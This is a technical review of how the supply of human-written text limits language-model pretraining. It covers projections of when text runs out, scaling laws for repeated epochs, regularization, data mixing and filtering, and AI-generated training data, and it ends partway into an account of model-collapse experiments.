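Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training text by giving equal weight to two projections. The first starts at 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and grows 2.4-fold a year, the average growth rate of the datasets used for about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The second converts a forecast of training compute, C, into a number of tokens, D, with D = √(20C/6), which follows from C = 6ND and 20 tokens for each of the model's N parameters. The combined projection reaches the stock of human-written text in 2028, at about 400 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal model trained on that much text would have 20 trillion parameters and take about 5 × 10^28 operations.

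The historical trend alone gives almost the same date. Growing from 10 trillion to 400 trillion tokens, a 40-fold increase, takes just over four years at 2.4-fold a year. The same arithmetic shows roughly how much each assumption matters.

| Change in the assumptions | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Effective stock of 1,000 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion | 1.4 years later |
| Effective stock of 100 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion | 1.3 years earlier |
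| Datasets grow 1.9-fold a year | 1.5 years later |
| Datasets grow 3-fold a year | 0.9 years earlier |
| Developers use 5 times as many tokens per parameter | 0.9 years earlier |
| Developers use 100 times as many tokens per parameter | 2.6 years earlier |

(The last two rows hold compute fixed. Five times as many tokens per parameter then means only √5 times as much text, because the model shrinks. The full forecast gives 2027 and 2025 for these two cases.)

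Because demand grows exponentially, even a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text moves the date it runs out by less than three years. The assumed growth rate matters about as much and is harder to defend, because datasets can keep growing 2.4-fold a year only if compute budgets also keep rising quickly. Limits on electricity, chip production and money could all slow that rise.

Developers' published token counts provide a check on the growth rate. The two largest counts the forecast used, both from 2024, were 12 trillion tokens for Mosaic AI's DBRX and 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. OpenAI and Google did not report dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens from those models' estimated compute, assuming the developers followed the 20-to-1 ratio.

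On the historical trend, the largest datasets should have reached about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. If the true figure is half of that, text will run out nine or ten months later than projected. Published counts may also include repeats, as *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns about the figures in open models' reports. A count of 60 trillion could mean 60 trillion distinct tokens, which would be more than half of the good text on the web, or four passes over 15 trillion.

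The forecast calls for caution because its estimate of the text stock depends heavily on what developers know how to use. The 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It assumed that about half of such text had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which limited the estimated stock to 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, and that models could train on the same text several times with little loss. These two findings account for most of the increase in the estimate from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens, while the amount of text in the world hardly changed.

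### What a repeated token is worth

Most of the evidence on reuse builds on one set of experiments. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They kept the form of the Chinchilla formula but replaced the token count D with an effective count, D′, and made a similar adjustment for models that are too large for their data:

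D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one). Each pass is worth a little less than the one before, and the decay constant R* sets how quickly the value falls. After R* repetitions, another pass is worth 1/e, or about 37%, of a pass over fresh text. The values below use the fitted R* ≈ 15.

| Epochs | Value of the whole run, in multiples of the unique text | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
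|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 65% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0% |

A direct comparison supports the figure for four epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion fresh tokens and another on four passes over 44 billion. The second model's final validation loss was only 0.5% higher.

By this formula, four passes over 100 trillion good tokens are worth about 370 trillion fresh tokens, which is in line with Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock. Sixteen passes would be worth about 1,050 trillion, but the developer would have to pay to process 1,600 trillion. If datasets keep growing at the historical rate, going from four passes to sixteen would delay running out of text by a little over a year.

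### When repetition does harm

Extra epochs can make the loss worse, which the formula doesn't allow for. Developers detect this by measuring the loss on validation text, which they keep out of training. During the first few epochs, the loss falls on both training and validation text. Later, the model overfits by memorising particular passages, and the validation loss levels off and then rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some of their runs, including some of 44 epochs, and their formula underestimated the final loss of those runs.

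Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The data term counts every repeated token as if it were new, and the last term adds a penalty for the repetition. P is a constant fitted to the runs. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the number of parameters per unique token, so a model with ten times the parameters has ten times the penalty for the same number of passes over the same text.

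The new law changes how a developer should use compute when text is scarce. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the best choice under the 2023 law is a model of 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs. Under the new law, it is a model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both. The smaller model's uncertainty was equal to guessing among 19.3 equally likely tokens, compared with 17.7 for the larger model.

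Lovelace and colleagues also explain why Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to favour more epochs over more parameters. Muennighoff's team took the constants for the basic formula from the DeepMind runs, and those constants fitted the team's own single-epoch runs poorly. The adjustment for repetition then compensated for part of the error, which made large models look less useful than they were. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to the Muennighoff team's runs, the disagreement disappeared.

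Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition without a fitted law. For models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, they recorded the loss after one pass over various amounts of fresh text, then used those results to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each repeated run. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as the same amount of fresh text. Later epochs lost value much faster when the model had few training tokens per parameter. At 5 tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeats fell to zero or below by eight epochs, but at 300 it was still about 65%.

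They define the critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average, and find that it is roughly 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24, where D includes repeats. That gives five to six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten to eleven at 300. Under the 2023 formula, the critical epoch count is about 25.

This lowers the estimate of how much reuse can add. At the critical count, a dataset is as useful as about 3.3 times as much unique text at 20 tokens per parameter, or 5.8 times as much at 300. Chai and Xiong's fitted law predicts that, with the amount of unique text fixed, the loss stops improving near that count, even when the developer chooses the best model size for each compute budget. These results are much closer to Epoch AI's cautious reuse factor of 3 to 5 than to the theoretical maximum of 16, but they come from models thousands of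 times smaller than the largest ones.

The order of the repeats matters too. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the same repeats across the training run.

### Spending compute to save text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite annual growth figures of about fourfold for pretraining compute and about 3% for web text. They therefore studied how low the loss could go on a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the usual settings, increasing either the number of epochs or the number of parameters eventually made the loss worse.

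They first changed the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so makes memorising harder. The best value for their largest models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual 0.1. With that change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 nats for an infinitely large model.

They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model starts from different random parameters and is trained on the text in a different order, so it may learn patterns that the others miss. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The limit for ensembles of many such models was 3.34 nats, or 3.27 after they adjusted the settings to suit ensembling.

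The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the estimated limit of combining larger models with larger ensembles. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model of 300 million parameters, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the benefit.

Lovelace and colleagues confirmed part of this result. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced their overfitting constant, P, by about 70%, but it increased the loss when the model went through the text only once. Strong weight decay therefore helps only when text is scarce relative to compute. With 250 million unique tokens, the higher setting was better above about 3 × 10^18 operations.

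Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained their models to predict the next token when random tokens in the preceding text had been hidden. For models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 200 million to 400 million unique tokens, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The gain is smaller than the one from weight decay and adds to it.

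If datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold saving in text would postpone exhaustion by just under two years, and a 1.3-fold saving by less than four months. Kim and colleagues project that the fivefold saving would persist with larger datasets, but this is unclear because they measured it at 200 million tokens, about two millionths of the good text on the web.

### Diffusion language models

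Ordinary language models predict text from left to right. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random positions, so each repeat of a passage gives it different tokens to predict. This may be why it can gain from many more repeats. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the 2023 formula to compare the two kinds of model on repeated text and reported an advantage for diffusion.

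Xu and colleagues reproduced this result and found that weak regularization in the ordinary models explained most of it. With 100 million unique tokens, 257 million parameters and the usual weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the figures were 3.48 and 3.42. (The loss for a diffusion model is an upper bound, so the small difference between the last two doesn't show that the ordinary model was better.)

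Ni and colleagues fitted a law for diffusion models to 21,345 training runs and also found a U-shaped validation loss. Their fit predicts that a model with 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion unique tokens about 1,100 times before its loss rose. Nobody has tested this, and the run would take about 7 × 10^25 operations, more than the estimate for GPT-4, to produce quite a small model. Diffusion models also needed two to five times as much text as ordinary models when both saw each text only once. They may therefore be a way to use spare compute, but there is little evidence that they learn more from scarce text than a well-regularized ordinary model does.

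### Mixing scarce text with plentiful text

So far the developer has repeated the whole dataset. More often, only part of it is scarce, such as mathematics or text in a small language, and the rest is ordinary web text. The number of passes over the scarce part is the number of scarce tokens the model processes divided by the number of unique ones. If 2% of a 50-billion-token run is German, and the developer has 50 million unique German tokens, the model goes through them 20 times.

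Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied mixtures of scarce and plentiful text in more than 2,000 runs at Apple, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They measured loss on the scarce text, usually German with 50 million to a billion unique tokens. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20, whereas the usual advice for a single dataset is about four. The model kept learning from the fresh English text, which limited memorisation. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss, and the pattern was similar for French, Swahili and mathematics.

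Repeating a small part of the data also has a limit. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. Still, a developer can repeat a small, valuable collection far more often than the whole web, which is useful because the best sources tend to be the smallest.

### Filtering hard or keeping weaker text

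A strict quality filter leaves better text but less of it, so the text has to be repeated more during training. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with models of 4.2 billion parameters trained on 84 billion tokens. In one run, they kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best and repeated it almost twice. This improved average scores on 19 language tasks. In another, they removed passages that overlapped with others and repeated the remaining text four times, but this did not help. They advised developers to filter only noisy collections.

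They also tried using computer code to make up for the shortage of text. Replacing up to half of the text with Python did not lower scores on language tasks. Doubling a dataset with code and then training on it four times would therefore give eight times as many training tokens, which they expected to be about as good as eight times as much fresh data.

Sedova and colleagues compared filters that kept the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of a web collection. The top 1% contained 26 million tokens. In runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, the top 5% gave the lowest loss. In longer runs, the model exhausted that set and the top 10% did better. After 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%.

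The best filter therefore depends on the compute budget. A developer with a small budget can filter strictly without having to repeat the best text much. With a larger budget, the tenth pass over excellent text may be worth less than the first pass over decent text. Villalobos and colleagues do note that one of the filtering studies they relied on found no benefit in using the rest of the crawl instead of repeating the best tenth. But if Sedova and colleagues are right, the share of the web worth using rises as training runs grow, and a fixed range of 10% to 40% will eventually be too low.

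### A hard limit or a rising cost

Villalobos and colleagues argue that public human text cannot sustain the growth of language models beyond this decade. Paying people to write more is unrealistic, since by their calculation 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Including private messages and closed platforms would raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens but delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Training on this text would also seriously breach privacy, and the text belongs to competing companies that are unlikely to pool it. Training on the same text repeatedly doesn't remove the limit either, since Chai and Xiong's results suggest that a fixed pool of text limits both how many passes are useful and how large a model can usefully be.

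The other view is that a shortage makes progress more expensive without stopping it. A developer who has run out of text can still train a bigger model on what there is. The refitted DeepMind formula shows how far this goes. For a model of 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens, the loss from limited size is about 0.013 nats and the loss from limited data is about 0.011. Making the model bigger can remove the first amount but not the second. Epoch AI's version of this calculation found that a developer could gain the equivalent of about 100 times more compute in this way before progress levelled off. (Both calculations go far beyond the data behind the formula. Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, which the formula cannot represent.)

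Villalobos and colleagues expect the supply of public text to run out, but they also expect developers to get around the shortage through more efficient training, other kinds of data and AI-generated text. AI companies have spent far more on compute than on data, and a shortage would give them a strong reason to spend more on data.

The evidence suggests that a shortage of English web text will make it increasingly expensive to improve models but won't stop progress, at least for the next few years. Developers can already use more compute to make up for limited text by training larger models, making a few extra passes over the data and applying stronger regularization. Each method has diminishing returns, and the largest data savings come from experiments on tiny datasets. Most other languages are already short of text. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that one large web collection contains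 only about 100 million usable tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 5 million parameters.

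## Adding AI-generated text to the training set

Extra epochs and stronger regularization help a model learn more from human text without changing the text. A developer can also give the text to another language model, the generator, and train on its output.

Adding AI-generated text helps only if it is better for training than the text it replaces. While fresh human text remains, each generated token replaces a fresh human one. Once the human text has run out, a generated token only has to be better than another repeat, so results from one case don't carry over to the other.

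### Four ways to generate text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) gives prompts for three methods and shows two of them applied to the same web page. The page advertises an intercooler, which cools the air going into a turbocharged engine, for Porsche 911s from 1978 to 1989. It repeats the product's name three times, claims twice the cooling area of the original part, explains that cooler air allows more power, and lists two finishes.

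The prompt for a plain rewrite is to write a full article with the same content in Wikipedia-style English. The generator, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, wrote three paragraphs that kept the figures and dropped the repeated headings. It also added a claim that isn't on the page, that the part is an ideal choice for owners who want better performance.

A different prompt is meant to produce question-and-answer pairs that cover everything on the page. Most of the pairs were accurate, but one answer gave the cooling area of the original part as 100% more than that of the original part. Another pair had a question about where to install the bolts, based on a misreading of "bolts in stock location".

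The generator writes textbook passages in two steps. It first reads a page and outlines a ten-chapter book on its topic for a chosen audience, such as schoolchildren or experts. It then writes each chapter from the outline alone, in about 450 tokens. The Porsche page might lead to a book on turbocharged engines with a chapter on why hot air makes fuel ignite too early. That chapter can contain little from the original page, and the generator has to supply the physics from what it learned in its own training.

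The fourth method joins several generated texts into one long document. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) tests two versions. The first places all the rewrites of a page one after another, followed by the original page. The second splits the page at several points and has the generator insert the reasoning that leads from each part to the next. Between the Porsche page's claims about cooling area and engine power, for example, the generator might explain that compressing air heats it.

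### Where new information can come from

A rewrite of the Porsche page contains what was on the page, plus whatever the generator added from its own training. People often argue that a generator can't help a new model trained on the same text, because processing data never adds information about the world.

A model doesn't learn everything in a text by reading it, and seeing the same facts in other words can help it learn more. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was trained on 1.3 million tokens of articles and then answered questions about them. Training on the articles repeatedly improved its accuracy by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of its own rewrites improved it by 16.6%. Because the model wrote the rewrites itself, the gain can't have come from a more knowledgeable model.

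However, generators do add information that isn't in the source documents. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used a model of about 1 billion parameters to turn 1,000 web documents into questions and answers. Only 34.8% of the results were faithful to the source, and 57.0% contained answers that were wrong or unsupported by the document. After they trained the generator with a reward for faithfulness, 96.1% were faithful. An unsupported answer may still be true, in which case a model trained on it learns a fact that the generator learned elsewhere.

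Small experiments with AI-generated text are hard to interpret because the text may carry knowledge from the generator's own training data. If a student model has 200 million tokens of human text and its generator trained on trillions, some of the gain may come from those trillions. A frontier developer that has already used most of the good text on the web can't count on that gain, because no generator has trained on a much larger stock. Kim and colleagues argue that this transfer isn't the main cause of their gains, since the benefit was larger for a student with 1.5 billion parameters than for one with 300 million. That is some evidence, but a larger student may also be better at absorbing knowledge from the generator.

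Yu and Xiong tested the point more directly by building a generator from their own 400-million-parameter model, and they kept most of the gain. But the process wasn't fully self-contained, because they still used other companies' models to judge the output.

An outside check can add information that neither the source nor the generator contained. If a generator writes a program and some tests, running the tests shows whether the program passes. Each result is only a yes or no, but a developer who keeps only the passing programs can end up with a collection more accurate than the generator's usual output. Arithmetic can be checked similarly, but checking a chapter on turbochargers this way would be expensive, if it were possible at all.

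### When fresh human text is still available

Kang and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered web text with AI-generated plain rewrites, question-and-answer versions or textbook passages. In the main runs, generated text made up none, a third, two thirds or all of the training set. They also trained about 400 models of up to 1 billion parameters to search for the best share more precisely. In both cases they measured the loss on human text such as books, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

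| Generated text | Used alone, compared with web text | Best share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rewrites | No better | About 30% at every scale tested |
| Questions and answers | No better | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% in larger ones |
| Textbook passages | Clearly worse | Often under 5% in small runs, rising with scale but generally below the share for rewrites |

(The 30% is approximate. The finer search went straight from 20% to 50%, although the main runs did include a third.)

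The formula L(D) = B/D^β + E, fitted separately for each mixture to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, predicted the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model at 200 billion tokens with an average error of about 0.4%. With a large training set, a mixture of one third rewrites and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times sooner than web text alone. A mixture with one third textbook passages had a lower loss than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but the loss stayed higher when two thirds of the mixture was textbook passages.

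Larger models seem to tolerate less generated text. Kang and colleagues extended their curves to bigger models while holding the data at 50 billion tokens. In these forecasts, a mix with two thirds rewritten text becomes slightly worse than one with one third, and the advantage of textbook passages shrinks. The forecasts go up to 400 billion parameters, more than 100 times the size of the largest model they trained.

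They also estimated E, the loss that more data and parameters can't remove, and found it lower for almost every kind of generated text than for web text alone. Here the training text and the test text differ, so E includes the loss caused by that mismatch as well as the loss caused by the unpredictability of the test text. A model trained only on advertisements would predict scientific papers poorly, however many advertisements it saw. The lower E therefore suggests that the generated text prepared models better for predicting books and papers. It doesn't mean that models can predict human writing better than its unpredictability allows.

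Much of the speed-up may come from cleaning, since the web text was unfiltered and rewriting removes repeated headings and broken sentences. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) made a harder comparison by using a strictly filtered web collection. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half taken directly from the collection and half generated from it. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 12 benchmarks when a 1-billion-parameter model generated the text.

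| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Half maths problems with solutions | 15.3 |
| Half tables, each with a question | 14.8 |
| Half questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Half step-by-step tutorials | 14.3 |
| DCLM, another filtered web collection, alone | 13.8 |
| Half Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.1 |
| Half summaries | 13.0 |
| The source collection alone | 11.8 |

Every kind of generated text in the table improved on its source. But plain rewriting did worse than DCLM, so a developer would have gained more by choosing better human text. The formats that beat DCLM reorganise a page into problems, tables or instructions.

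Some of their advantage comes from resembling the tests. Tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test with questions about passages, by 18.7 points over DCLM. They lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against assuming that text matching a benchmark's format is better training text in general.

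### When the human text has run out

Kim and colleagues reused the set-up from their earlier work on unlimited compute, with 200 million tokens of web text (164,000 pages) and a model of 300 million parameters. Without generated text, their lowest loss on held-out web text was 3.55 nats. They then had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite every page up to 32 times, which produced about 3.7 billion tokens, over 18 times the original amount. Mixing these into the training data lowered the loss to 3.41, where it appeared to level off.

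To convert the gain into text saved, they used a law from the same earlier work, L(D) = 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89. The saving is the ratio of the amounts of human text that would give the two losses:

((3.55 − 1.89) / (3.41 − 1.89))^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.47

The paper's own figure for the saving, calculated from unrounded losses, is 1.48. Joining the rewrites of each page into one long document increased the saving to 1.64, and inserting reasoning into the page increased it to 1.80. The advantage of long documents grew with the number of generated texts per page. It also held when the test documents were short, so the improvement wasn't limited to reading long ones. Ensembling several such models lowered the loss further, so a developer can combine the two methods.

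If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a 1.48-fold saving postpones a shortage by about five months and a 1.80-fold saving by about eight. This assumes that savings measured on 200 million tokens would hold for trillions.

Yu and Xiong report much larger gains from a method called SynPro. They trained each model on a tenth of its compute-optimal amount of human text, plus rewritten and reformatted versions of that text, until the model stopped improving. Then they retrained the generator that produced those versions, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that the current model could still learn from. The generator wrote a new batch, and the cycle repeated.

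They compared SynPro with simple repetition by working out how many fresh tokens would have given the same average accuracy on nine benchmarks as each method. SynPro was worth 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as repetition for the model with 400 million parameters, 3.7 times as many for 1.1 billion, and 3.4 times as many for 2 billion. The two larger models scored slightly higher than models trained on the same number of fresh human tokens.

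That measure makes small differences in accuracy look large. For the smallest model, going from 34 billion to 48 billion fresh tokens raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a fraction of a point is worth billions of tokens. The loss on held-out web text gives a more modest result. For the model with 1.1 billion parameters it fell from 2.855 nats with repetition to 2.771 with SynPro. Putting those losses into the formula above gives a saving of about 1.5, close to what Kim and colleagues found for simple rewriting. (This is a rough comparison, because the models and training settings differed.)

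If the aim is to predict human writing, the safer estimate is therefore that adding generated text makes a fixed stock of text last 1.5 to 1.8 times as long. The gain may be larger for answering factual questions, because question-and-answer text trains that skill directly. Kang and colleagues found a five- to tenfold speed-up, but their runs used as much fresh web text as they needed, so the result doesn't show that a fixed stock would last five to ten times as long.

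### Choosing the generator, the source and the share

Beyond a fairly low threshold, larger generators don't produce better training text. Kang and colleagues compared Llama 3 generators with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion model was better than the 3-billion model, but the 70-billion model was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse. Niklaus and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 family and found a threshold of about 1 billion parameters, even when the student model had 6.2 billion. The two groups used different prompts, models and measures, so the exact threshold is uncertain. More complicated instructions also raise the threshold. A prompt that asked the generator to plan before rewriting worked better with 4 billion parameters than with 1 billion.

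The tasks a generator was trained on may matter more than its size. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, was the best of six small generators, and Niklaus and colleagues suggest that this is because its post-training included rewriting tasks.

Poor source text is usable if the rest of the mixture is good. Niklaus and colleagues turned low-quality web pages into tutorials and mixed them with high-quality pages. A model trained on this mixture scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for the high-quality pages alone and 8.8 for the low-quality pages alone. When they mixed the same tutorials with low-quality pages, the score was 9.6.

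Epoch AI's estimate of the supply excludes 60% to 90% of web text as too poor to use, and rewriting might recover some of it. But DCLM alone scored 13.8, so the recovered text was still worse than a well-chosen collection of human text.

Recommendations for the share of generated text range from about 30% to over 80%, partly because the studies used different measures and had different amounts of human text available. Kang and colleagues arrived at 30% by measuring loss on human text when more web text was available. Niklaus and colleagues tested shares from 10% to 90% and got the best benchmark scores at 60% to 80%. In the runs with 32 generated texts per page, Kim and colleagues got the best results when generated text made up roughly 70% to 85% of what the model processed, since the only alternative was to repeat the same 200 million tokens more often. A developer who has plenty of good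 text and cares about general prediction can reasonably start near 30% and increase the share as human text becomes scarce.

### How much compute generation takes

Writing a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on one, so a generator of G parameters uses G/(3N) times as much compute to write a token as a model of N parameters uses to train on it once. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and a 300-million-parameter student, that is almost nine times as much. With a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and a 70-billion-parameter student, it is under 1%. (Real costs are somewhat higher, because the generator also has to read the source and because writing one token at a time uses chips less efficiently.)

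Yu and Xiong measured the same trend. Training and running their generator took 26.7% of total processor time for the 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for the 1.1-billion-parameter model.

A small generator keeps the cost low even for a very large dataset. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to write FinePhrase, a public collection of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU-hours. An earlier collection of 400 billion tokens, written with a 70-billion-parameter generator, took about 352,000 GPU-hours. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that similar chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, FinePhrase would cost $22,000 to $44,000 and the earlier collection roughly $530,000 to $1.1 million.

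For frontier models, training on the generated text takes more compute than generating it. Suppose a developer rewrote 100 trillion good tokens 32 times, with the same ratio of output to source as Kim and colleagues. This would produce about 1,800 trillion tokens and, with an 8-billion-parameter generator, take about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is less than a thousandth of the compute for the projected run that would use up the text on the web, which would train a 20-trillion-parameter model on 400 trillion tokens. Training that model once on the rewrites would take more than four times as much compute as the projected run.

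Published figures for training compute usually leave out the compute used to generate data. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies, over later periods. The rest includes experiments, unreleased models and data generation, but they don't have a separate figure for data generation.

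### What developers have disclosed

Generated text now makes up a large part of some pretraining sets. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens to pretrain Arcee's models. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, 1 trillion were in other languages and 800 billion were code. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion. If all the generated text went into that mixture, it made up about 40%.

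Developers also add generated text when they use other people's datasets. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a pretraining set of 12.5 trillion tokens that includes synthetic question-and-answer pairs. About 70% of the set comes from Nvidia's Nemotron family of datasets, which includes Nemotron-CC. Nvidia rephrased two trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC.

Generated text can supply kinds of coding data that are less common in ordinary repositories. The 10.6-trillion-token pretraining set described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) includes generated code reviews, explanations, tests and translations between programming languages.

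Some developers use no human text directly. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a fully AI-generated dataset built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and reports that a 600-million-parameter model trained on it did much better than the same model trained on web data. Independent evidence is less favourable. When Niklaus and colleagues trained their own model on SYNTH, it scored 10.0, compared with 13.8 for DCLM. Both results can be correct, because the benchmarks and training set-ups differed and SYNTH's builders wanted a model that could answer questions without post-training. But the disagreement makes it risky to conclude that generated text can replace the web.

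These disclosures complicate Epoch AI's forecast of when human text will run out. Epoch projected demand from the growth of published token counts, but a count of 20 trillion tokens may include 8 trillion that a model wrote. If so, growth in the counts overstates how quickly developers are using up human writing.

### Signs of a bad mixture

The most direct warning that generated text is harming a model is a higher loss on held-out human text than the loss from a training run of the same length without generated text. The held-out text has to be human-written because generated text tends to be more predictable, so a low loss on it may mean very little.

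Average benchmark scores can hide a weakness in one skill. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, models trained only on generated text did worse on everyday common sense but well on factual questions. Replacing half of the generated tutorials with web text raised the average score from 12.3 to 14.3. A developer who sees reading scores rise while common-sense scores fall probably needs more human text.

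Repetitive wording in generated text is a warning sign that developers can check for before training. Of 10,000 maths problems generated by Alibaba's Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same word. SmolLM2 followed the instructions less reliably, and in a sample of 1,000, 68% of its outputs had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen 3's. Yet the model trained on SmolLM2's varied text scored higher. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the variety, though the correlation between rigid formatting and scores was fairly weak (−0.29). If later generators are trained on such uniform text, the loss of variety can accumulate and lead to model collapse.

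## Checking generated data for error and lost diversity

Model collapse can happen even to a model with only two parameters. Suppose we measure the heights of 100 people and fit a bell curve to them by estimating the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). We then draw 100 new heights from the curve, discard the originals, fit another curve to the new heights, and repeat. Over many rounds the curve gets narrower, even though each step is reasonable.

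It narrows because the fitted mean is always in the middle of its own sample, so distances from it are slightly smaller, on average, than distances from the true mean. With n samples per round, the expected variance after k rounds is

(1 − 1/n)^k × the original variance.

For n = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

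Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance removes the bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any single run still goes to zero. For example, if each round multiplied the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chances, the average factor would be 1, but a run that got one of each would be left with 0.75 of its variance.

This kind of collapse is very slow when each round uses many samples. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of rounds it takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round. With a billion samples per round, it would take about a billion rounds.

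Rare cases disappear much sooner. If a word appears once in a large body of text, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all in a new sample of the same size. A model that learns word frequencies by counting will then never produce it again. Suresh and colleagues showed that a word with λ appearances in the original text survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A sharper version of their formula gives these approximate chances:

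| Appearances in the original text | Survives 1 round | Survives 10 rounds | Survives 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

### Collapse in a language model

The best-known experiment on language models is in Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They name three causes: finite samples, models that can't represent the true distribution, and imperfect training. Only the first affects the bell curve above, but all three can affect a language model.

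The researchers started with OPT-125m, a pretrained model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced a dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, continued this way for nine generations, and repeated the whole experiment five times.

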